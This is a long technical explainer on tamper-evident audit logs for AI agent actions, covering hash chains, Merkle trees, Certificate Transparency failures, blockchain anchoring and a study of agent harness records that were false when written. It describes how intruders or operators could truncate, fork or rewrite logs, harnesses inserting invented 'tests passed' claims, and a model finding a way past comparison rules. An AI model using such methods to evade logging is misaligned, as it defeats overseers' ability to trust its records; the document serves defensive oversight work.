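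In *Faster Yet Safer* (2022), Hoang, Wu and Yuan report that the tag is only 8 bytes long but takes up 19, because the system writes it as text and adds a label. An average entry is about 378 bytes. They also report that the 40% is the low end of the extra delay for a single system call on a busy machine, and that whole programs that log heavily slowed down by only 8% to 11%.

Hoang and colleagues' system, QuickLog2, keeps one combined tag for the entire log. It XORs each new entry's tag into the combined tag, then discards the entry's tag. This is safe only because every entry has its own key. If two entries shared a key, an intruder could swap them without changing the combined tag. QuickLog2 signs a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings.

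A single tag doesn't guarantee fast logging, though. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, tested both systems under much heavier loads than their designers had used. Even on one core, programs took several times as long as without logging, and the slowdown grew with the number of cores. Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, attaches a tag to every entry but lets the cores work in parallel. The tags raised its average overhead from 9.5% to 15%.

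The tags take up negligible space in a log of tool calls. At 19 bytes each, tags for all the recovered actions from the July attack would take up about 335 kilobytes.

A missing entry can do more harm than a changed one. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 move to the next key after each entry without recording which key they used. If the system drops one entry, the auditor uses the wrong key for every later entry, and all those checks fail. WinSeal numbers its entries and chooses the key by number, so the entries after a gap can still be verified. Mishra and Sekar acknowledge that an attacker could overload the system on purpose and hope that the gap looks accidental.

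### Why stored tags must be encrypted

Zhao and colleagues' system, Nitro, takes a middle course. It keeps a running tag, as QuickLog2 does, but occasionally saves an encrypted copy of it in the log. A toy example with four-bit tags shows why the copies need encryption:

| Entry | Entry's own tag | Running tag | One-time mask | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | 1011 | 0101 | 1110 |
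| 2 | 0110 | 1101 | 1110 | 0011 |
| 3 | 1100 | 0001 | 1001 | 1000 |

Each running tag is the XOR of all the entry tags so far. If an intruder takes over after entry 3 and finds plain copies of the running tags in the log, the intruder can delete entry 3 and put back 1101, the running tag after entry 2, as the current tag. The auditor then computes 1101 for the two remaining entries and accepts the log.

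Plain tags for individual entries would be just as useful to the intruder, who could XOR 1100 out of 0001 to get 1101. An operator therefore can't make a running tag more informative just by storing every entry's tag beside it.

Nitro XORs each copy with a one-time mask. It derives the mask and the next key from the same secret, then overwrites that secret. The intruder finds 0011 for entry 2 but can't turn it back into 1101 without the mask. The auditor has the starting secret, so they can recompute every mask.

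KennyLoggings has no running tag, so it needs another defence against truncation. Hoang and colleagues suggest having the machine sign a known message just before an audit. If someone has shortened the log, the machine can't produce a matching signature because it has already erased the key it would need.

Suppose Nitro saves a copy of the combined tag every 100 entries and entry 250 changes. The copies at 100 and 200 still match, but the later ones don't. The auditor can trust the first 200 entries and knows the damage begins somewhere in the next 100. Zhao and colleagues' proof covers only the entries up to the last matching copy. Because the tags combine by XOR, the auditor could probably also check entries 301 to 400 separately, using the difference between the copies at 300 and 400. Damage to one processor core's entries doesn't affect the other cores' tags.

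Zhao and colleagues simulated tampering after two known attacks, repeating each experiment 20 times. Nitro always revealed the tampering and identified the unmodified entries. But for this test it saved a tag for every entry, so the result doesn't show how well occasional tags locate damage.

### Overlapping signatures

Another option is to keep several combined signatures, each covering a different selection of entries. Cryptographers call this a fault-tolerant aggregate signature. In a small example, six entries share four combined signatures, A to D, and each entry belongs to a different pair:

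| Entry | Combined signatures that include it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, C |
| 3 | A, D |
| 4 | B, C |
| 5 | B, D |
| 6 | C, D |

If entry 1 is bad, A and B fail. C still proves entries 2, 4 and 6, and D proves 3, 5 and 6, so all five good entries are still proven. Only entry 1 belongs to both A and B, so the auditor also knows which entry is bad.

If entries 1 and 2 are both bad, signatures A, B and C fail. D still proves entries 3, 5 and 6, but entry 4 loses its proof though it is undamaged. The auditor can't tell it apart from the bad entries, because the same three signatures would fail if entries 1 and 4 were bad. It is worse if entries 1 and 6 are bad, because they share no signature, so all four signatures fail and all four good entries lose their proof.

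To tolerate *d* bad entries, the assignment of entries to signatures must be a *d*-cover-free family. This means that for any entry and any *d* others, at least one signature covers that entry and none of the others. Every good entry then has at least one valid signature, as long as no more than *d* entries are bad. The assignment above is 1-cover-free.

Cover-free families come from coding theory, and the combined signatures work much like the parity groups in the Hamming code. Both methods can locate only a limited number of errors. Unlike two flipped bits in the same parity group, which cancel out, two bad entries still make their shared signature fail.

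The total signature must grow with the log. A signature of *l* bits can lead to at most 2^*l* different results. If *d* of *n* entries are bad, there are C(*n*, *d*) possible sets of bad entries, and the check has to distinguish them all:

C(*n*, *d*) ≤ 2^*l*

With *l* and *d* fixed, a large enough *n* always breaks this limit.

The number of combined signatures can grow slowly as the log grows. Seventeen are enough to tolerate one bad entry among the 17,613 recovered actions. Each action goes into a different set of eight of the 17 signatures, and there are 24,310 such sets.

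Tolerating ten bad entries takes far more signatures. One construction uses the same kind of curves as Reed–Solomon fragments and gives each entry its own curve of degree at most 2, in a form of arithmetic with only 27 values. There are 27³ = 19,683 such curves, enough for all the actions. The system keeps 567 combined signatures, one for each of the 27 values at each of 21 positions, and adds each entry to the 21 signatures on its curve. Any two curves meet at no more than two positions, so ten bad entries can spoil at most 20 of a good entry's 21 signatures, leaving at least one valid.

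This is still only about 3% of the 17,613 signatures the log would need if each entry had its own. Single entries are also quicker to check, because each combined signature covers only about 650 actions. But the operator has to choose *d* in advance, and if more than *d* entries are bad, some good ones may lose their proof.

*Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes LogFAS, a scheme that lets an auditor check any chosen subset of entries. It uses an incremental hash, which multiplies each entry's hash by a separate random number and adds up the results. The auditor must hash every entry in the subset, but needs only a small, constant number of slow public-key operations.

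Subset checks make it possible to search for damage by halving. If the first half of the log passes, a single bad entry must be in the second half, which can then be split and checked the same way. Finding that entry among 17,613 actions would take at most 15 checks. The saving shrinks as more entries are damaged. Halving works with any secure scheme that can check subsets, but LogFAS is not a safe choice because Hartung also broke it in a 2017 paper on attacks against secure logging schemes.

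### Finding damage and repairing it

The Hamming code can repair a wrong bit once it has located the error, because the bit has only one other possible value. A log entry has far too many possible values to be repaired this way. A failed tag can show which entry is bad, but restoring the entry normally requires an undamaged copy.

A single flipped bit is an exception, because the auditor can flip each bit of the damaged entry in turn until the tag matches. This takes at most 1,600 attempts for a 200-byte entry. It works even if the whole log has only one tag, made by combining the entries' tags with XOR. If the recovered actions took up 200 bytes each, the auditor would have about 28 million bits to try. The search would take about two seconds at the 73 nanoseconds that Hoang and colleagues report for checking a 256-byte entry, but it wouldn't help if someone had rewritten a sentence.

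A similar search found why a public log failed. Certificate Transparency logs are public lists of the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. The operator hashes each certificate, combines all the hashes into a single root hash, and regularly signs it. On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program run by Andrew Ayer found that the signed root hash of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log didn't match the log's first 65,569,149 entries.

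*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) recounts how Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. Ayer computed the entry's correct hash, flipped each bit in turn, and found one of the results in the log's tree of hashes. The hash's first byte should have been 10110111, but the log had used 10110110. The certificate was undamaged, but DigiCert had signed a root hash that depended on the incorrect hash.

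DigiCert couldn't repair the log. It was infeasible to find a certificate that matched the wrong hash. DigiCert also couldn't sign a corrected root hash for the same number of entries, because monitors treat two different root hashes for the same length as evidence of tampering. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) announced that Chrome would stop counting new receipts from the log, and found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. A hardware error or a cosmic ray could have flipped the bit.

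Web users noticed nothing, because browsers already required certificates to carry receipts from at least two logs. The operator of an audit log can reduce the risk of such a failure by recomputing each hash from the stored entry, preferably on a different processor, before signing anything that depends on it.

Oak 2022, a log run by the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, had the opposite problem. Its hashes were correct but some entries were wrong. Gable (2022) traces the fault to a database migration in December 2021 that lost some certific

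records. When someone resubmitted those certificates, the log returned the new submission times for the old entries. After an outside report in March 2022, Let's Encrypt scanned about 160 million entries in under eight hours and compared the suspicious ones with a copy that Google kept. It found 370 wrong entries and restored them from Google's copy, which predated the fault.

The errors had gone unnoticed for more than three months. Gable believes most monitors check only new entries. Let's Encrypt planned to add a monitor that regularly rereads its logs from the beginning and recomputes the hashes.

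## How can outsiders check that nobody has rewritten the log?

An operator that holds all the keys, including the starting key, can rewrite its own log and seal it again so that it passes every check. An outsider can catch this only with a fingerprint of the log from before the rewrite.

An auditor can check entries against the latest fingerprint of a hash chain, but this takes a lot of data. Confirming that one entry belongs to a chain of 100,000 requires at least one hash for every later entry, which averages 50,000 hashes, or 1.6 megabytes. A Merkle tree reduces this to 544 bytes.

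### Merkle trees

Ralph Merkle described the structure in a 1979 doctoral thesis. The logging software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries the tree looks like this, where each label gives the entries that a hash covers:

```
                     root
              /                \
          1–4                    5–8
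        /     \                /     \
     1–2       3–4          5–6       7–8
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   1     2   3     4      5     6   7     8
```

Suppose that an auditor has the root and wants to check entry 3. The operator sends the entry and three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The auditor then works upward:

1. Hash entry 3 and combine the result with hash 4 to get 3–4.
2. Combine 1–2 with 3–4 to get 1–4.
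3. Combine 1–4 with 5–8 to get the root.

If the result matches the root the auditor already had, entry 3 is in the log at that position, unchanged. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. A forger who had changed entry 3 would need different hashes that lead to the same root, which nobody can feasibly find.

Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For 100,000 entries the limit is 17 hashes, because 100,000 lies between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). At 32 bytes each, 17 hashes take up 544 bytes. A proof for a log of the 17,613 recovered actions of the July attack would need at most 15 hashes.

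For *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach built a log of this kind and loaded 80 million events into it. A proof for a randomly chosen event was about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, with a new signature after every event, which is ample for tool calls.

The proof reveals only the entry in question, since the rest of the log appears as hashes. A customer can therefore check the entries about its own data without seeing anyone else's.

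An auditor may also want every entry of some type, such as all deletions, and proof that the operator left none out. Crosby and Wallach give each hash in the tree a flag showing whether any entry below it is a deletion, and include the flags in the hashes above. If only entries 3 and 6 are deletions, the operator sends both entries along with the hashes and flags for 4, 5, 1–2 and 7–8. Those four flags are off, so there are no other deletions. This works only if the software flagged each entry correctly when adding it.

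### Proving that the new log extends the old one

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log with a given root hash. The auditor also needs a consistency proof, which shows that today's log still contains everything in last week's.

Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. The log now has eight, and the operator sends the hashes for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The auditor combines the hashes for 1–4 and 5–6, which should give the old root. The auditor then combines the hashes for 5–6 and 7–8, and combines the hash for 1–4 with the result, which should give the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries must be the same in both logs, because both calculations use the same hashes for them.

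If the operator had changed entry 3, no hash for entries 1–4 would fit both roots. The auditor would also detect truncation, because a log of five entries cannot extend one of six. The auditor only has to keep the latest root and the number of entries. For a log of 100,000 entries, the proof needs at most 18 hashes.

Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs that included Yeti 2022, the log ruined by a flipped bit, uses both proofs. When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed, timestamped receipt. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that anyone who has seen the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and that failure to provide one is evidence that the log is not working correctly. An AI operator could give customers similar receipts for actions an agent takes on their behalf.

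The proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor, and require whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting root to auditors immediately. Otherwise the submitter could later help the operator remove the entry. They suggest that auditors could save effort by checking a random selection of roots, which would probably catch an operator that tampers regularly. If auditors check one root in ten, an operator has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of getting away with 30 separate forgeries. But an operator covering up one accident may need to forge only one root, and would have a 90% chance of getting away with it.

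### Showing different logs to different people

An operator could also equivocate by showing the regulator a log with the 09:14 deletion and the customer a log without it. Each log has valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither reader would notice anything wrong from their own log alone.

The readers can expose the operator by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator signed two histories, which makes the deception hard to deny. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) points out that the operator also has to keep the deception up forever, because every later root it shows the customer must extend the false log. A single comparison at any time would reveal the fork.

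Getting readers to compare roots has proved difficult. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the operator of a Certificate Transparency log can evade the checks by showing different versions of the log to different people, so users must trust the operator. The usual proposed solution is a gossip protocol, in which users' software automatically exchanges the roots it has seen. According to Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), most proposed transparency systems relied on gossip, but the few existing protocols were not ready for deployment.

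Hardware can also prevent a machine from giving different answers to different peers. *Right to History* (2026), which applies Certificate Transparency's design to the actions of AI agents, cites a system by Chun and colleagues that does this by giving each machine a small, trusted, append-only memory. With this memory, a group can tolerate faults in up to half of its members instead of a third, but it runs about 4% slower.

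Certificate logs have forked, but by accident. In 2016 the certificate issuer Izenpe used the same signing key for its test log and its public log, which produced two incompatible sets of signed roots. Ayer (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, argued that this had to count as proof of misbehaviour, because otherwise any dishonest operator could claim that a conflicting root came from a different log. Chrome stopped accepting the log, as Sleevi (2016) announced in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*.

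A log run by the security company Venafi forked in February 2017. In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, Topletz (2017) attributes the fork to an outage of Amazon's storage service, after which the log automatically restored data and signed inconsistent roots. The log lost no certificates, but in *Upcoming Log Removal*, Sleevi (2017) announced that Chrome would drop it too.

The same thing could happen to an audit log. If an operator restores last night's backup and keeps logging, the new entries replace those written since the backup, and the result looks just like tampering. Before logging resumes, the operator should recover every entry that the last published root covers. If that is impossible, the operator should close the log and start a new one whose first entry explains why.

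In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. Four involved inconsistent roots. A security breach caused only one of the 23, and the talk's abstract on transparency.dev attributes the failures to innocent operational mistakes. The checks have therefore proved good at finding accidents, but their record is weaker evidence that they would catch a careful operator who shows a false log to only one victim.

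### Where to anchor a fingerprint

Anchoring means placing a fingerprint of the log with a party or system outside the operator's control. It gives auditors a common root to check against, so they don't have to find each other first. Crosby and Wallach mention the simplest version, which is to print the root in a newspaper. The main alternatives require trust in different parties:

| Anchor | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Main weakness |
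|---|---|---|
| Witness | The witness, to keep its records and not help the operator | The operator can show different roots to different witnesses |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and signing key | It will stamp two conflicting logs |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, to show everyone the same log | Users still have to compare roots |
| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not reverse its history | The auditor must know which account belongs to the operator |

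A witness is an outside party that stores the log's length and latest fingerprint. The customer or regulator who may later audit the log can be a witness, since the two numbers fit in a short email. If several organisations need to rely on the log, they can use several witnesses, each of which requires a consistency proof before signing a new fingerprint. One dishonest witness can't help the operator fork the log if there are four witnesses and every fingerprint needs three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one honest witness would have to sign both versions.

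*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a trusted notary. Devices send it the hash and time of each log entry, and every hour it builds a hash tree from them and publishes the root. It also gives a receipt to anyone who dealt with the device, so they can prove that an entry existed even if the device's owner deletes the log. This would suit AI agents that place orders or sign contracts with other companies. The notary needs about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, and one server can process about 700,000 entries per second.

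A timestamping authority receives a hash and returns a signed statement of when the hash arrived. This prevents backdating, because an operator that rewrites March's log in June can only get a June timestamp. But the authority normally returns the timestamp to the operator, which can discard it. If the operator shortens the log and keeps only the older timestamps, the auditor may not know that later ones existed.

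A transparency log is a public Merkle tree whose entries include the audit log's roots. The auditor can look up all the roots an operator has published, and the operator can't withdraw one unnoticed. The risk of equivocation moves from the AI operator to the company that runs the transparency log, which usually has less reason to lie about the agent's actions.

On a public blockchain, thousands of computers keep the same record, so it is much harder for an operator to show different versions to different people. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, argue that this is the only option that needs no prior agreement on whom to trust. That claim is a little too strong, because they also say that the operator must announce its account and the address of its anchoring program through some other channel. Otherwise, an operator could anchor a different history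 from each of two accounts and later choose which one to present.

For internal audits, they recommend a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite. They say a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain makes sense when two organisations are in dispute and never chose a neutral party. Most AI operators know who their customers and regulators are, so a witness will usually be enough.

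### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested a recorder for agents that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain anchors. Each entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers forbid logging it.

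Every 100 entries form a batch, which the paper calls an epoch, with its own Merkle root *M*_*t*. The recorder then links the batches:

*R*_*t* = *H*(*M*_*t*, *R*_(*t*−1))

Only *R*_*t* and a link to the previous anchor go to the blockchain, so the log's contents stay private. The recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key, which lets the operator disclose three entries out of a thousand. But all the keys in a batch come from one batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch.

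The median time to record an entry was 47.6 microseconds, and each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The paper's abstract presents the larger figures as the overhead, but the increase is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Every hundredth entry takes longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also closes the batch and signs the anchor. A real system could do this in the background.

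These figures come from synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 entries. The only real data were five recordings of a coding agent, with 38 entries in total. On those, the full system added about 14 microseconds per entry.

For the tampering test, the researchers changed a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, including the last two:

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
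| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 caught | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The tree detected them because the verifier could compare the entry with the hash saved when the batch closed. Only anchoring detected forks, since each branch of a fork is consistent by itself.

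The results depend heavily on what evidence the verifier has. The paper assumes that at least one of three things survives a break-in: the anchors on the blockchain, the verifier's keys and any outside monitoring, or a copy of the log made on another machine beforehand. The verifier needs the anchors to detect forks and, according to the paper, needs the outside copy to detect that entries were cut from the end of the log after a break-in.

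In the chain-only test, the altered log appears to have kept its old hashes. An intruder who recomputed the hashes from the change onward would have escaped detection at all ten positions. The trees protect the log no better than the chain does if the intruder can also replace the saved hashes.

The researchers didn't test a witness, a timestamping authority or a transparency log. Their finding that only the blockchain version allowed neutral verification therefore doesn't show how well those cheaper options would have done.

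### The gap between anchors

An anchor protects only the entries logged before it. Until the next anchor, an intruder or a dishonest operator can rewrite later entries, and no outsider will have a fingerprint that reveals the change. Anchoring more often leaves fewer entries exposed but costs more.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test network and used it to project prices. The estimates below are for 100,000 entries, at one entry per second, on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on the Ethereum blockchain:

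| Entries per anchor | Longest exposure | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

Anchoring directly on Ethereum in batches of 100 would cost $6,885, or 3,000 times as much. These prices assume fixed fees and an exchange rate of $2,500 per ether, so they could change a lot. Koisser and Sadeghi dismissed public blockchains as too slow and expensive for device logs, but batching removes most of that objection for a single agent.

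Agents rarely act at a steady rate of once a second. At the average pace of the July attack, 100 entries would have taken about 37 minutes to accumulate, and an intruder could have rewritten any of them in that time. Anchoring at fixed times as well is safer, and one anchor a minute would cost about $3.30 a day at the projected price.

Anchoring at fixed times also makes delays visible. An operator that wants to hide an action can postpone the next anchor while it edits the log, and outsiders cannot distinguish this from a network failure. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that someone must monitor whether anchors arrive regularly to catch such delays. The operator should therefore anchor even when nothing has happened, so that it always has to explain a missing anchor.

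An anchored 32-byte root can confirm that a recovered entry is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a lost entry from it. If the operator loses the log, or claims to have lost it, the anchors show only that a log existed and, if they include a count, how many entries it had. The operator and the auditor therefore need a separate agreement on who keeps copies of the entries and the proofs.

### Halo-record and the internet drafts

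Halo-record, Brian Kuan's logging tool, can send the number of records and the latest hash to a witness. Suppose the witness stores these on Wednesday, and an operator later deletes Tuesday's records and seals the chain again. An auditor can recompute the chain up to the stored number of records, and the resulting hash will not match the one the witness has.

Halo-record's witness proves completeness, as the tool's documentation says, but only for records that the witness's fingerprints cover, because a witness can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. An operator can also keep the witness file on its own machine, which is useful for testing but proves nothing to a customer. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a hosted witness.

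The software is still new. PyPI's *recent updates for halo-record* (2026) dates version 0.1.1 to 12 June 2026, and Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters were engineers and security researchers trying it out. The software can supply evidence to an assessor, but it is not a certification.

Several people have proposed common formats for agent logs as Internet-Drafts. These are working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a hash chain with optional signatures and timestamps. *NHE Reasoning-Audit Log* (Ruvalcaba, 2026) covers an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and lets the operator erase an entry's content while keeping its hash. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) describes signed records that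 an auditor can check offline, and lists seven competing drafts, including Sharif's.

| Draft | Expires | Outside anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 19 February 2027 | Optional, but recommended at the two highest of five trust levels |
| Ruvalcaba | 12 February 2027 | Operators that must rule out a complete rewrite need an anchor or a signature |
| Sahu | 17 February 2027 | Optional, but necessary for detecting truncation |

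None of the three is an adopted standard. The "Standards Track" label on Sharif's and Ruvalcaba's drafts gives only the status their authors hope for. The IETF's record for the first version of Sharif's draft lists it as an individual document that no part of the organisation has taken up. A product that claims to follow one of these drafts is following a proposal that may change or lapse within months. Even version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, which passed the IETF's review, has only experimental status.

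Ruvalcaba allows either an anchor or a signature, which is also too lenient for a dispute with an operator that holds the signing key. Another draft on the IETF website avoids this problem by treating the organisation that keeps the log as untrusted. Independent witnesses check that each new root extends the last, sign it, and publish their signatures where that organisation can't remove them.

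## What if the record was false or incomplete when it was written?

Suppose the harness runs `rm -r /srv/build/cache` but logs `ls /srv/build/cache`, a harmless command that lists the folder's contents. Hash chains and outside anchors such as Agent Flight Recorder's will protect this false entry just as well as a true one, because they can prove only that the entry hasn't changed since the harness wrote it.

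In *HEARSAY*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would detect records that were false or incomplete when written. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made aider write inaccurate records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement that every test had passed, though the model had produced no such statement. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

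The study first appeared in September 2026. Its name comes from the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what happened. The researchers ran five coding harnesses on 14 tasks, eight modelled on real production failures and six from a standard set of programming problems. Each harness attempted each task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In November, they ran three of the harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which added 84 runs.

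### Entries that are missing from the start

Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but its saved record includes neither the reply nor the rejection. The unmodified harness omitted tool calls from its records of 19 of the 28 GPT-5.5 runs. Of the 412 calls the model sent, 37 were missing.

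SWE-agent didn't run the calls it refused, so these gaps hide only what the model tried to do. An investigator would still want to know about a refused call that would have deleted a database. The gaps also depend on how the model behaves. By the study's automatic count, SWE-agent left a misleading record in 4 of 28 runs with Claude, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. Switching models could therefore make an operator's log less complete, even if the logging software stays the same.

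Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself wrote both the log and the checksum. Claude Sonnet 5 made these judgments from the source code, and human reviewers checked hardly any of them. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard.

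*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that stronger seals would not help. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent to outsiders. In one case, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In another, it also sends *c* without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log, its signatures and its anchors are the same in both cases, so a check that reads only the log must give the same answer. If it accepts the claim, it will be wrong in the second case. The agent's own log can therefore never confirm such a claim, however well the operator seals it. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one unapproved email, provided that the list of approvals is complete.

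The auditor needs a record from another source, such as the company's mail gateway. In one of Zhao's invented examples, the agent's log passes every check and shows three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which without another record of who sent the fourth email, so the gateway should record the sending program as well as the account.

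Approvals raise the same problem. In another example, the agent's log contains a confirmation of an email from its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. Company policy required an approval on the server, so the email broke the rules even though the log made it look approved.

An entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but not the query or the data returned. An operator can also hand over only part of a log, and each entry in that part can still pass its own check. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) recommends that every exported log state which period it covers and whether the entries for that period are complete. If the software can't determine whether they are complete, it should report the log as incomplete, which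 the system in that paper originally failed to do.

### Can a careful reader tell?

A false record might still look odd to someone who reads it closely. To test this, Dai and colleagues took 115 records from the Claude runs and made a copy of each in which they removed one entry, rewrote one, or added one for something that never happened. They kept refining the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could no longer reliably pick the altered one. Each reader then judged one version at a time. Three people from a panel of 20 read each version, and the majority decided.

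| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but largely because it flagged more records, altered or not. The gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate is about 43 percentage points, the same as Claude's. False alarms matter a lot when tampering is rare. If 10 records in 1,000 were altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them along with 52 unaltered records, while Gemini would flag about 9 along with 413 unaltered ones. Claude may have had an advantage because it had also driven the runs, but the researchers had tuned the alterations so that Claude would miss them.

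Every reader found removed entries harder to spot than invented ones. DeepSeek noticed 80% of the inventions but only 22% of the removals.

The records were still useful. The models correctly identified the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But they overstated the share of their quoted passages that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

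How an investigator words the question also matters. When the researchers asked Claude what had happened in the 14 aider runs with the invented test result, it repeated that result every time as something the agent had reported. When they asked whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14. But even when asked this directly, neither Claude nor DeepSeek could distinguish records with a reply left out from honest ones.

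### A second writer

A reader who has only the harness's record has nothing to compare it with. A second writer, a program outside the harness that keeps its own log of the same run, provides another record. Dai and colleagues put second writers at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. A monitor on the machine where the agent works logs every process that starts and every file that changes. It also logs each process's exit code, a number that normally shows whether a program succeeded.

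An auditor then compares the two accounts in both directions. For the build server, the comparison might look like this:

| Second writer's log | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to list the cache folder | The same request | Match |
| Model asks to delete the cache folder | Nothing | Omission |
| Nothing | Model reports that the user approved | Invention |

Looking up each entry from the second writer's log in the harness's record reveals what that record omits. The reverse lookup reveals entries in the harness's record that somebody invented or rewrote. Each record format needs a short rule for splitting it into entries, and some also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

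The comparison found all 28 of aider's deliberate falsehoods. The researchers then tested it on altered records from the other runs, reading each record without its original, as an auditor would:

| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
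| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are the cleaner test, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before those runs began. When they compared 199 unaltered records with the log of a different run, the check flagged every one, so the zeros don't mean it was too lenient to flag anything. The omission check correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, because they were missing SWE-agent's tool calls. The 52 in the last row would be 47 without a correction made to the scoring method after the runs.

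The DeepSeek result better indicates what happens with an unfamiliar harness. With only the exemptions the researchers named in advance, the reverse check wrongly flagged 32% of the unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from a run's final tool output, which the harness records but never sends back to the model. Operators should therefore expect to tune the rules on unaltered records before relying on the alarms.

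A model with access to the rules found one way to get a false entry past them. A small fix blocked that method but caused a few false alarms.

The monitor on the machine matters because a harness can also give the model false output. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failed test's output to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The proxy's log then contained the same false output as the record, but the exit codes revealed the failure every time. Process logs might also have exposed the false tool calls in the transcripts of the July attack.

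The second writer adds little overhead. The proxy typically added about a millisecond to each model call. The second log needs roughly as much space as the harness's record, though the researchers' implementation used nearly three times as much because it saved every version of the files that two harnesses kept rewriting.

The study's tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so it doesn't show how well the comparison would work on an agent that runs for days. The monitor also sees only a command's exit code, not its output. If the harness changes the final output of a run, which the model never receives, the reverse check can't detect the change. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the comparison therefore missed a failed test that had been changed to a pass.

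The second log's safety also depends on how well it is separated from the agent. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the outside world only through the proxy, and nothing bypassed it. An agent with administrator rights might be able to bypass such a proxy, so the second log needs its own machine and credentials, as a backup copy does.

### Copies held by the model provider

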